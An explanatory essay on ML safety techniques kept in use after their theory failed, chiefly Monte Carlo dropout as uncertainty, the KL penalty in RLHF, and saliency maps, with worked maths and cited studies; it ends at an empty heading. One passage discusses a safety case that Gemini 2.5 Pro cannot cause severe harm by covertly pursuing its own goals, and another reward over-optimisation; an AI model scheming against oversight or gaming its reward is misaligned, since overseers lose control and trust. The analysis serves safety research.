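# Safety techniques that stayed in use after their theoretical justification failed

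## What does it mean for a technique's justification to fail?

Machine learning developers use many techniques to make systems safer or to detect when their output shouldn't be trusted. Many of these techniques come with a rationale, a theoretical reason to believe that the technique does what people use it for. Sometimes a proof or an experiment undermines the rationale, but people keep using the technique. Three well-known examples are Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout), which uses random variation in a network's predictions as a measure of uncertainty; the KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to its starting point while it is trained on human preferences; and saliency maps, which are images marking the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for a model's output. Their rationales failed in different ways and to different degrees, and some of the results against them have drawn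 serious replies.

### Weights and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program gets this direction from the gradient, which lists how fast one quantity (here, the error) changes as each of several others (here, the weights) changes.

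*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 0.5, the input (2, 4) produces 6 + 2 = 8. The gradient with respect to the input is (3, 0.5), so a small rise in x₁ changes the output six times as much as an equal rise in x₂. The simplest saliency map computes this gradient for every pixel of an image. Another popular method multiplies the gradient by the input, which here gives (6, 2), and the arithmetic alone doesn't determine which pair should be called "importance".

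Dropout switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at each training step. This reduces overfitting, in which the network fits quirks of the training examples at the expense of the general pattern. MC dropout still switches off random units at prediction time, runs the same input through the network many times, and uses the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty.

### Posteriors and how to approximate them

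Bayesian inference is a rule for revising probabilities using data. It starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possibility before the data come in. The rule multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability of the data under that possibility, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

Suppose a drawer holds a fair coin and a trick coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Someone takes one at random, tosses it, and gets heads. The posterior probability that it is the trick coin is 0.5 × 0.9 divided by (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.64. After three heads in a row, it is about 0.85. The remaining uncertainty about which coin was drawn is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and more data would reduce it. Uncertainty about how a fair coin will land next is different, because more tosses would not reduce it.

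In a Bayesian neural network, the posterior spreads probability over all the settings of the weights that are compatible with the data, and a prediction averages over those settings. Where plausible settings give different predictions, the data don't determine the answer. Practitioners can compute this posterior exactly only for the simplest networks, so they turn to variational inference, in which they choose a simpler family of distributions and search for the member closest to the posterior. The family they choose limits how close they can get. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two weights. If the two depend on each other, the true posterior looks like a tilted oval, and a family that contains only upright ovals cannot match it. The best available fit is too narrow, which makes the network's predictions look more certain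 than they should.

"Closest" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

Two properties of KL divergence cause trouble for real techniques. First, it is not symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters. For two outcomes with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, but KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Second, the formula for KL(P‖Q) divides by zero if Q gives probability zero to an outcome that has positive probability under P.

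The same formula appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, developers first build a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs as a stand-in for what people want, and then train a language model to score well on it. The KL penalty charges the language model for moving away from a reference model, usually its own earlier self. Training maximises the expected reward minus β × KL(π‖π₀), where π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the price. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out what the ideal solution looks like:

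π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward for output x and Z rescales the total to one. This is the shape of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as prior and the reward in the role of evidence. If the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2, and the rewards are 0 and 1, then with β = 1 the ideal model gives B about 0.40. Halve β and B rises to about 0.65.

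### Safety arguments

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe, made up of claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that links the two. Engineers call the finished product a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that, in addition to evidence, a safety case must include reasons why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and the conditions under which the argument is valid.

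The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the step that links evidence to a claim the warrant. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives an everyday example. You hear a knock (the evidence) and conclude that your friend is very probably at the door (the claim). The inference is reasonable only because you expect your friend at that hour (the warrant).

A hospital might use a network to read scans. The claim is that the system is acceptably safe because it refers doubtful scans to a doctor. The evidence is that MC dropout produced widely spread predictions for most of the past scans the network got wrong. The warrant is that the spread measures what the network has not learned, so it will also be wide on unfamiliar scans. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) supplied this rationale and described a similar use, in which inputs with high uncertainty are passed to a human.

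A rationale, then, is usually part of the warrant. When it fails, it leaves a gap in the support for the claim, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call undercutting in *Assurance 2.0*. Rebutting the claim would instead require evidence that it is false. The hospital's system may still be safe, but the argument no longer shows that it is.

### Technique, performance and rationale

A technique is a procedure, its performance is how it scores on tests, and its rationale is the reason for expecting it to work. Any one of these can fail without the others failing.

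*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls Bayesian neural networks theoretically correct but reports that they have consistently done worse in benchmarks than deep ensembles, which average several networks trained from different random starting weights. This is probably because the usual Bayesian approximations settle around one good setting of the weights and miss the others. Deep ensembles began as an avowedly non-Bayesian method and became the practical standard because of their results, and Bayesian explanations of why they work came later. A technique can also fail separately from its justification, when the procedure that runs on the computer differs from the one described in the paper.

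A technique's rationale matters even when its scores hold up, because the scores describe only the inputs that somebody tested. In use, a system receives different inputs, a change known as distribution shift, and this is where safety problems tend to arise. A good rationale gives a reason to expect the technique to keep working on those inputs. Without one, that expectation needs other support.

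### Four ways to fail

A justification fails most plainly when the mathematics connecting the technique to its purpose contains a mistake. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found one in the theory of Gaussian dropout, a relative of MC dropout that multiplies signals by random noise instead of switching units off. Its Bayesian interpretation assumed a prior proportional to 1/|w| for each weight w. The area under that curve near zero is infinite. In standard networks the data do not rule out a weight of zero, so the area stays infinite after the update, and no rescaling can bring the total to one. The posterior that variational inference was supposed to approximate therefore does not exist. The algorithm still gave good results. Hron and his co-authors suggested that this is because the quantity it optimises cancels part of the problem and behaves like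 ordinary fitting with a penalty on the weights.

A derivation can also be valid while the software does something else. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes such a case in the code for KL penalties. Programs cannot compute the divergence exactly for a language model, so they estimate it from sampled outputs and differentiate the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but its gradient is not, because changing the weights also changes which outputs are likely to be sampled, and the differentiation ignores this. With the most obvious estimate, the logarithm of π(x)/π₀(x), the resulting gradient averages exactly zero, so the penalty only adds noise. A popular alternative estimate does pull the model back, but in the simplest setting it follows the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), which has the two distributions in the wrong order, and so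 leads to a different model from the one in the theory. The paper lists TRL and Open Instruct, two widely used open-source projects, among those that such errors might affect.

Software that does not optimise its stated objective need not perform badly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studied the version that the training algorithm GRPO made popular, which has this mismatch. It trained stably in the paper's experiments, but the version with the correct gradient produced better models.

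In other cases the theorem is true and the code implements it correctly, but the safety property does not follow. Conformal prediction, for example, attaches a set of possible answers to each prediction. If new cases resemble the calibration data, a theorem guarantees that the sets contain the right answer at least, say, 90 per cent of the time, averaged over all cases. A diagnostic system could meet this guarantee even if its sets always contained the right answer for 90 per cent of patients and never did for a particular group making up the other 10 per cent.

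The KL penalty's rationale failed because an inference drawn from Korbak and his colleagues' identity did not hold. The identity is still correct, but it does not guarantee that a model which stays close to its reference in KL divergence is protected against errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can vanish if very large errors are common enough, although the reward models they measured did not appear to have such errors.

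Finally, the justification may never have been more than an intuition. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. It cited "threat modelling and examples" to support one premise, that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that this support was a short paragraph of analogy. It also gives counter-examples, including a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 with no stealth involved. An intuition like this can be right, but it has no proof to check, so the only way to test it is to look for cases where it fails.

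The justifications in the three main cases fell short in different ways. The derivation behind MC dropout is invalid, and people also draw a conclusion from the method that the theory does not support. The theorem behind the KL penalty is true, but it does not guarantee the safety property, and the software does not match the theorem. Saliency maps rested mostly on intuition, though a few have proven properties that are weaker than what users infer from them.

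### What counts as a case

A technique counts as having stayed in use after its justification failed if it meets four conditions: someone published a rationale for it, someone later published a result against that rationale, people still use the technique, and they still cite the rationale when they do. Many techniques have weak theory behind them, but most of those do not meet all four conditions.

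MC dropout meets all four criteria. Gal and Ghahramani published its rationale in 2016. In 2018, Hron and co-authors, including Ghahramani, showed that the divergence the rationale relies on is undefined, and proposed a repair. Le Folgoc and colleagues later called the method essentially non-Bayesian. In July 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still described it as a widely used baseline and explained it as variational inference. The KL penalty also meets the criteria. Shah and colleagues call it ubiquitous, and in December 2025 they still listed protection against over-optimising the reward among its purposes.

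Saliency maps meet the first condition, though awkwardly, since their rationale was more an intuition than a theory. A paper that presents a method as showing which features influenced a model's output still makes a definite claim, and an experiment can count against it.

The conditions exclude Bayesian neural networks, whose rationale still holds even though their performance is a problem. They also exclude deep ensembles, which did not start with a Bayesian rationale, and any technique whose users have given up the old explanation and now defend it on test results alone. The result against a rationale need not be final, because critics can be wrong and a rationale can be restored in a weaker form, as happened with dropout.

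## Does Monte Carlo dropout measure what a model does not know?

MC dropout measures how much a network's predictions change when random parts of the network are removed. Users rely on a theoretical argument by Gal and Ghahramani to treat this as a measure of what the network has not learned, but the argument has serious gaps. One is that it uses an undefined divergence, though this has a partial repair. Another is that, at a fixed dropout rate, the spread of the predictions need not shrink as the training data grow, whereas epistemic uncertainty should. In some tests the spread gives a useful warning, but in others it stays flat where it should rise, or is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

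### The procedure

A developer trains a network with dropout in the usual way, at a dropout rate of, say, 10 per cent. Most developers then turn dropout off and multiply the weights by 0.9 to compensate, since all the units are now active at once. To use MC dropout, the developer leaves it on and does the following with each new input:

1. Switch off each unit at random with probability 0.1.
2. Run the input through the rest of the network and record the output.
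3. Repeat with a fresh random selection each time, often 20 to 100 times.
4. Take the average of the outputs as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty.

For a numerical prediction, the developer also adds a constant to the variance to allow for noise in the data. Gal and Ghahramani made 1,000 passes to draw their plots, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The method works on any network already trained with dropout.

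A classifier can output a probability near 1 for an input far from anything in its training data, so Gal and Ghahramani warned against reading that probability as confidence. MC dropout produces a set of probabilities for each class, one from each pass. When a yes-or-no classifier's passes average 0.5, the spread helps distinguish two cases. If every pass gives 0.5, the input may be ambiguous. If half the passes give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the answer depends on which units are on, and users of the method take this as a sign that the network has not learned the answer.

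Entropy quantifies the difference. The entropy of a probability p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. The entropy of the average probability measures total uncertainty, and here it is 0.69 in both cases. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate passes gives the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is 0 in the first case and about 0.64 in the second.

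### The Bayesian derivation

Gal and Ghahramani started from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its covariance function specifies how the outputs at any two inputs vary together. With a common choice of covariance function, a Gaussian process fitted to data makes more confident predictions near the training points than further away, which is how an uncertainty estimate should behave. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such process into another.

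They chose a covariance function that averages over infinitely many random units:

K(x, y) = ∫ p(w) p(b) σ(wᵀx + b) σ(wᵀy + b) dw db.

Here w and b are a unit's random weights and offset, and σ is the nonlinear function the unit applies. Replacing the integral with an average over finitely many random draws turns the process into a layer of a neural network, with one hidden unit for each draw. Stacking such layers turns a deep Gaussian process into a Bayesian neural network.

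The next step is variational inference over that network's weights. For the family of approximating distributions, Gal and Ghahramani took the ones that dropout itself generates. Each layer has a matrix M of fitted weights, and each column of M, which holds the weights leading out of one unit, either keeps its values with probability p or becomes zero. Writing ω for all the weights, q for the approximating distribution and X and Y for the training inputs and outputs, variational inference minimises

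−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω)‖p(ω)).

The first term is small when the network fits the data despite the dropped units, and the second grows as q moves away from the prior. Minimising their sum is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between q and the posterior.

Both terms then turn into something familiar. To estimate the first, one can draw a single random selection of units for each training example and compute the error, and dropout training does exactly this. The second reduces, by an approximation that holds when there are many hidden units, to a penalty on the squares of the weights. Developers call this penalty weight decay and often use it anyway. The total is the ordinary objective for training with dropout:

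(1/N) Σ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Σ (‖Wᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖²),

where N is the number of examples, E is the error on each one and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. On this account, anyone who had trained a network with dropout and weight decay had already carried out approximate Bayesian inference, and each random pass is a draw from the approximate posterior. The derivation even supplies the constant for noise. Its variance is 1/τ, with τ = pl²/(2Nλ), where l expresses how quickly the developer expects the function to vary.

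Gal and Ghahramani claimed that a dropout network is "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" of a deep Gaussian process. The equivalence is between two training objectives and does not establish how good the approximation is. A Gaussian process tends to become less certain away from the data, but a poor approximation of it may not.

### The original tests

Gal and Ghahramani tested this behaviour by training networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then extending the predictions far beyond the training period. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle. Without MC dropout, the network gave a senseless value with no indication of uncertainty. With it, the value was just as wrong, but the spread widened, as it did for a Gaussian process. The spread widened this way with rectified linear units,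 whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off.

They also rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps. The network classified it as a 1, then briefly as a 5, then as a 7. In the middle of the sequence, its outputs varied widely from pass to pass.

The main numerical evidence came from ten standard regression datasets, scored by log-likelihood, which is higher when predictions are accurate and suitably confident. MC dropout beat two specialised Bayesian methods on all ten. On Boston house prices, it scored −2.46, against −2.57 and −2.90. But the same network with a dropout rate of zero scored −2.59, almost matching the better of the two Bayesian methods. Much of the score on this dataset therefore seems to come from the noise constant, which was tuned on validation data. That constant is the same for every input, so it cannot help distinguish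 familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

### An undefined divergence

Suppose a network has a single weight, its fitted value is 2, and dropout keeps it with probability 0.9. The approximating distribution then puts probability 0.9 on exactly 2 and 0.1 on exactly 0. The true posterior is a smooth curve that spreads probability over a range of values, so any single value has probability zero. Computing the KL divergence between the two requires dividing 0.9 by zero, so there is no finite quantity to minimise.

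Hron and colleagues showed that this happens in general. Under dropout, the weights leading out of a unit always lie on one line, running from zero to their fitted values. A smooth distribution over several weights gives any line zero probability, so mathematicians call the dropout approximation singular. The same paper's objection to Gaussian dropout does not apply here, because Gal and Ghahramani used an ordinary Gaussian prior and their posterior exists. But dropout's distribution cannot be compared with that posterior using the KL divergence.

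Gal and Ghahramani recognized this problem. In the appendix to their paper, they replaced each exact point with a narrow Gaussian, which makes the divergence finite, and noted that the divergence goes to infinity as the Gaussian's width shrinks to zero. They used the smallest width that a computer can represent, about 10⁻³³ in their example. At that width, the term that would otherwise go to infinity is a large constant, which they dropped because constants don't affect which weights are best. In his thesis, Gal later proposed rounding the weights in both distributions to a fine grid instead, so that both distributions have the same possible values.

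Hron and colleagues proved that the two remedies lead to the same result. As the bumps narrow or the grid becomes finer, the divergence goes to infinity, but the part that does so is the same for every setting of the fitted weights. Subtracting it leaves a finite quantity, which they called the quasi-KL divergence:

QKL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(q/p)].

Here q is the probability dropout assigns to each of its points, p is the height of the smooth curve at that point, and the average is over dropout's points. This quantity has the same gradient with respect to the fitted weights as the objective Gal and Ghahramani used, so dropout training was already minimising something well defined.

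An ordinary KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The quasi-KL divergence used in the repair compares a probability with the height of a curve, so its minimum may not be zero. It can rank dropout distributions, but it cannot show that the best of them is close to the posterior. It also lacks a property that statisticians use to choose the settings of a prior. Hron and colleagues suggested that this may be why users of MC dropout usually have to find those settings by trial and error.

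They left open whether minimising the new quantity gives a sensible approximation to the posterior, but one check was encouraging. When they used it to fit a flat Gaussian to one with more dimensions, the best fit matched the result of principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

### A cloud of points

Le Folgoc and colleagues instead looked at the shape of the approximation. If dropout can switch each of P weights on or off, the approximate posterior puts all its probability on 2^P points, one for each combination. They fitted a curve made of ten bumps, so the model had ten weights and dropout had 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models. They knew the true weights because they had generated the data. None of the 1,024 points matched those weights, so MC dropout gave the true model zero probability.

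An ensemble of five separately trained networks is also just five points and will almost certainly miss the exact truth. For prediction, it is enough that some points come close and that the spread of all the points is proportional to the uncertainty.

The main difficulty is the scatter of the points, which all come from one set of fitted weights with some replaced by zero. If the fitted values of two weights are 3 and 0.5, the four points are (3, 0.5), (3, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0). The data might determine the first weight almost exactly and leave the second nearly unknown, but dropout would still move the first by 3 and the second by only 0.5. Le Folgoc and colleagues call this arrangement an artefact of the method's design. MC dropout produces many peaks even when the true posterior has only one.

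They also offered a different interpretation, in which dropout changes the Bayesian model. Each weight has a switch, with a prior probability of being on. The method fits a single best value for each weight and then draws the switches from their prior, without updating it on the data. All the randomness in the predictions comes from the switches, so its amount depends on the prior probability, which the user picks in advance.

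### More data, same spread

A model with one weight shows the consequence. Let y = wx plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true w is 2, every training input is x = 1, dropout keeps the weight with probability 0.9 and there is no weight decay. When dropout removes the weight, the output is 0 regardless of the weight's value, so only the other passes affect the fit. Training sets the weight to the average of the observed y values, which is about 2. At prediction time, the output for x = 1 is about 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6.

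This calculation does not depend on n, the number of training examples. With a standard Gaussian prior, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1), which is about 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000, while dropout's stays at 0.6. Dropout's standard deviation depends on the size of the weight. If the true value were 20, it would be 6, even though the data would determine the weight just as precisely.

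Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved a general version in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Duplicating every example in the dataset does not change the distribution of a dropout network's predictions, whereas a Bayesian who received the same observations many times would become more certain. The three researchers called the result "somewhat contrived", but said it exposed a clear shortcoming in dropout, whose rate does not depend on the data.

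They were concerned with reinforcement learning, where a program has to keep trying actions whose value is uncertain and stop once it has tried them enough. One of Gal and Ghahramani's original experiments may show the problem. They used dropout's randomness to make a simulated agent explore, and the agent reached a given level of reward in 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for a standard method. After about 1,000 batches, it stopped improving. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to the agent still making random moves when the standard method had stopped exploring.

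The one-weight model is an unfavorable test of dropout because it has no spare units. With squared error, the average training error over many random passes equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions. Training therefore favors networks that give similar outputs whichever units are missing, and a large network can achieve this at the training inputs by distributing the computation over many units. Training does not enforce this agreement at other inputs, so the spread of predictions can be narrower near the data than far from it, even if it does not depend on how much data there was.

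Large networks can compensate for the dropout rate too. In one of Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiments, networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty by the end of training. In the one-weight model, increasing the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Learning the dropout rate

Defenders of the method answer Osband's objection by saying that a developer doesn't have to fix the dropout rate, but can tune it on validation data or learn it during training. In the one-weight model, a dropout rate of about 0.25 per cent would give the right standard deviation after 100 examples, and 0.0025 per cent would do so after 10,000.

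The best-known way to learn the rate is Concrete dropout, which Gal, Hron and Alex Kendall introduced in 2017. Chavare (2026) describes how it works in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*. Ordinary dropout multiplies each unit by 0 or 1, and the jump between them leaves no gradient for adjusting the rate. Concrete dropout instead multiplies each unit by a random number between 0 and 1, usually close to 0 or 1, that varies smoothly with the rate. Training can then adjust the rate along with the weights. An extra term in the objective rewards randomness, which keeps the rate from falling to zero.

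Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation as data accumulate, but they point out that nothing guarantees how quickly it improves or how close the result comes to exact Bayesian inference. The result can be far off, as it is in the one-weight model, where removing the weight makes 100 observations less likely by a factor of about e²⁰⁰. Choosing the dropout rate by minimising the quasi-KL divergence therefore gives a rate of practically zero. The standard deviation then falls from 0.6 to almost zero, when the correct value is 0.1.

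In a large network, other units can compensate for a dropped one, so the dropout rate need not collapse. The 25 dropout rates in Chavare's network all started at 10 per cent and ended between 7.8 and 14.3 per cent. But the original objection applies to this version of Concrete dropout in another form. The term that rewards randomness has a fixed weight of 0.001, and the other term measures relative error. Duplicating the dataset would change neither term, so the learned rates would stay the same unless someone lowered that weight as the data grew.

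### Tests with a known answer

The theory does not settle whether MC dropout works well in practice. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested it on artificial problems with known true functions. In the first set, the function was a wave added to a random curve. They generated 15, 50 or 150 noisy training points, with a gap in the middle of the range. They then compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose posterior they sampled by a slow but accurate method.

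Both Bayesian models became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but MC dropout's uncertainty was roughly the same everywhere. The result was similar on a two-dimensional problem with no training points inside a circle, where the function rippled. The Gaussian process had higher variance inside the circle, but the dropout network's variance stayed constant even though its errors there were large.

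Training several dropout networks from different random starting weights and combining their predictions improved the uncertainty profile. The predictions were similar where there was data and differed where there was none, so the combined spread widened where data was missing. An ensemble trained without dropout resembled the Bayesian models even more closely. The improvement therefore seems to come from the different starting weights, as in a deep ensemble. Training several networks also removes the main attraction of Monte Carlo dropout, which is that it requires only one.

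These networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units in the first problem, and the dropout rate stayed at 0.15 regardless of the number of training points. A learned rate or a larger network might do better. Gal and Ghahramani's much larger networks did become less certain outside their training data. Djupskås and colleagues wrote that rejecting the method altogether would require further experiments.

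### Tests on practical problems

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, found a more worrying result with an existing cough-detection network. They ran MC dropout with 20 passes on 12,161 recordings that people had made on their own devices, many of them containing speech or background noise. The average uncertainty was higher for correct predictions (0.571) than for wrong ones (0.451). When they kept only the half of the predictions with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy fell from 78.2 to 60.4 per cent, whereas discarding half at random would have left it about the same.

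Their explanation is that the classifier was consistently wrong about unfamiliar sounds. It mistook speech for coughing whichever units were dropped, so the passes gave similar outputs. The conclusion is limited because the figures 0.451 and 0.571 measure total entropy, not just the epistemic part, and total entropy depends heavily on how extreme the average probability is. It is also limited because the researchers used the classifier as it was, without tuning the dropout rate.

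Other signals from the same network did work. Rescaling its probabilities, adjusting the threshold for reporting a cough, and keeping only the most confident half of its predictions raised accuracy by more than 11 points over the original classifier. The distance between the network's internal representation of a recording and those of confirmed coughs also separated false alarms from real coughs, with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network therefore contained information about which recordings were unfamiliar, but dropout failed to reveal it.

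MC dropout did much better in Chavare's test, which used a network to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. The data came from 90 simulated crashes with different steel thicknesses, 85 for training and five for testing. For one point on the beam, Chavare counted how often the simulated position fell within two standard deviations of the prediction. This should happen about 95 per cent of the time if the model is well calibrated.

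| | MC dropout with learned rates | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Time steps inside the band | 100% | 42.2% |
| Average width of the band | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |
| Training runs | 1 | 10 |

The ensemble was more accurate but far too confident. Nine of its ten networks had converged on nearly the same solution, with the same error, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Any method based on disagreement can have this weakness, as dropout did in the cough study.

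The test is small, with five crashes and one point on the beam, and the 101 time steps within each crash are not independent. Dropout's bands were about equally wide for all five crashes, from 12.6 to 15.3 mm. The crash with the largest error had the widest band, but one with a middling error had the narrowest. A band of roughly constant width can have excellent coverage if the width is right, which is easier to achieve when the test cases resemble the training cases, as they did here.

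*Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, 2026) combines the average and variance of the passes into a single score, which was much higher for inputs plainly different from the training data. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median score was 0.33 on new digits and 19.19 on pictures of clothing. Subtler changes were harder to detect. For a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, adding noise to the passenger records cut accuracy from 77.6 to 62.9 per cent, but the median score rose only from 0.026 to 0.028.

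The results do not support treating the spread of predictions as epistemic uncertainty without first checking it on the task at hand. The spread can be useful, but its usefulness seems to depend on the network, the dropout rate and the kind of unfamiliar input.

### Why people still choose it

Some papers from 2026 still present the Bayesian derivation as settled. Hoblos and colleagues write that MC dropout "has been shown to approximate Bayesian inference", and they describe their own extension as a fully coherent Bayesian method. Solkhan and colleagues introduce MC dropout in similar terms, citing Gal and Ghahramani, before reporting that it failed on their recordings. Chavare is slightly more careful, saying that one can interpret a dropout network as an approximate Bayesian one.

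In *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design*, Nguyen and Nghiem (2026) used MC dropout to decide which heating and cooling settings to try next in a simulated building, always choosing the setting with the most uncertain prediction. They warn that the link with Bayesian inference "holds only approximately" and that the method may underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. This is a drawback for their purpose because an exploring program most needs to find the settings far from that data. They add that the results are sensitive to the dropout rate.

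These papers give mostly practical reasons for choosing the method. Hoblos and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks require too much computation. Nguyen and Nghiem have to retrain their model whenever new measurements arrive, and the alternative they considered, a committee of networks, would require retraining every member each time. Chavare trained the dropout network in 2.6 hours on a basic graphics processor, while the ensemble took about ten hours on a much faster one. Solkhan and colleagues chose MC dropout because they could add it to a finished classifier without retraining it. On their prototypes, which run on small computers costing 30 to 90 dollars, they cut the number of passes to between five and ten.

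## Is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty really Bayesian inference?

The ideal result of training with a KL penalty provably has the same form as a Bayesian posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley also argued that the reward acts as evidence and that the penalty explains why trained models keep their original diversity. But a reward is evidence only under an extra assumption about what its numbers mean, and the formula also describes models that give one answer almost every time. Some popular training software also optimises a different objective from the one in the proof.

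### The objective and its optimum

A language model assigns a probability π(x) to each possible output x. If training only maximises the average reward, the ideal model always produces the output with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they point out that a perfect reward would not prevent it. Even if one sentence really is the best, the model should still be able to produce others. Researchers have seen milder versions, with repetitive or less fluent text, in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

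RLHF therefore subtracts the KL penalty and maximises

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln [π(x) / π₀(x)],

where r is the reward and β is again the price of moving away from the reference model π₀. A little algebra gives the best π. Combining the two sums and taking −β outside gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) ln [π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))].

The quantities π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) are positive but don't add up to one. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, π*, and the objective becomes

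J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and any other model scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) relies on this identity and cites Korbak's work for it.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the reference model strongly prefers the one with the lowest reward.

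| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Reference × exp(reward), for β = 1 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.48 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At β = 1, the optimal model gets an average reward of 2.76 and a penalty of 1.67, for a score of 1.09. A model that always answers C gets a reward of 5 but a penalty of ln(1/0.01) = 4.61, so it scores 0.39. The reference model has no penalty and scores 0.34. At β = 0.5 the penalty counts half as much, and complete collapse to C is almost optimal, with a score of 2.697 when the best possible is 2.704.

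### The Bayesian reading

If π* is a posterior, with the reference model as prior and the reward as evidence, then training amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a simpler family of distributions for the closest member. Here, that family consists of the distributions the network can represent.

The appendix to their paper makes this literal by defining an event, "x is optimal", whose probability is exp(r(x)). Since a probability can't exceed one, the reward must be zero or negative. In their example, r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a sentence is inoffensive. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the reference model's sentences, given that they are inoffensive. One could sample from this distribution without any training by generating sentences from the reference model and keeping each with probability exp(r(x)).

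In the Bayesian reading, the penalty changes the goal of training from finding a single best output to matching a whole distribution. Korbak et al. said this explains why the method can "maintain the fluency and diversity of the original LM". Reward maximisation without a divergence leads to degenerate text, while generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence without being reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of the KL-penalised method. They concluded that the method works because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. The comparison supports distribution matching in general, but it doesn't show that the target is a Bayesian posterior, because a distribution can be a sensible target without being one.

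They called their proposal preliminary and acknowledged its limits. It did not explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, the average reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the divergence from the reference model, and it offered little guidance on choosing training settings. It also took the reward model as given, although reward models are imperfect stand-ins for what people want. In two studies they cited, annotators agreed with one another only 68 and 72 per cent of the time, so there may be no single set of preferences for a reward to represent. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), kept the Bayesian framing and described alignment as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about human preferences.

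### Is a reward evidence?

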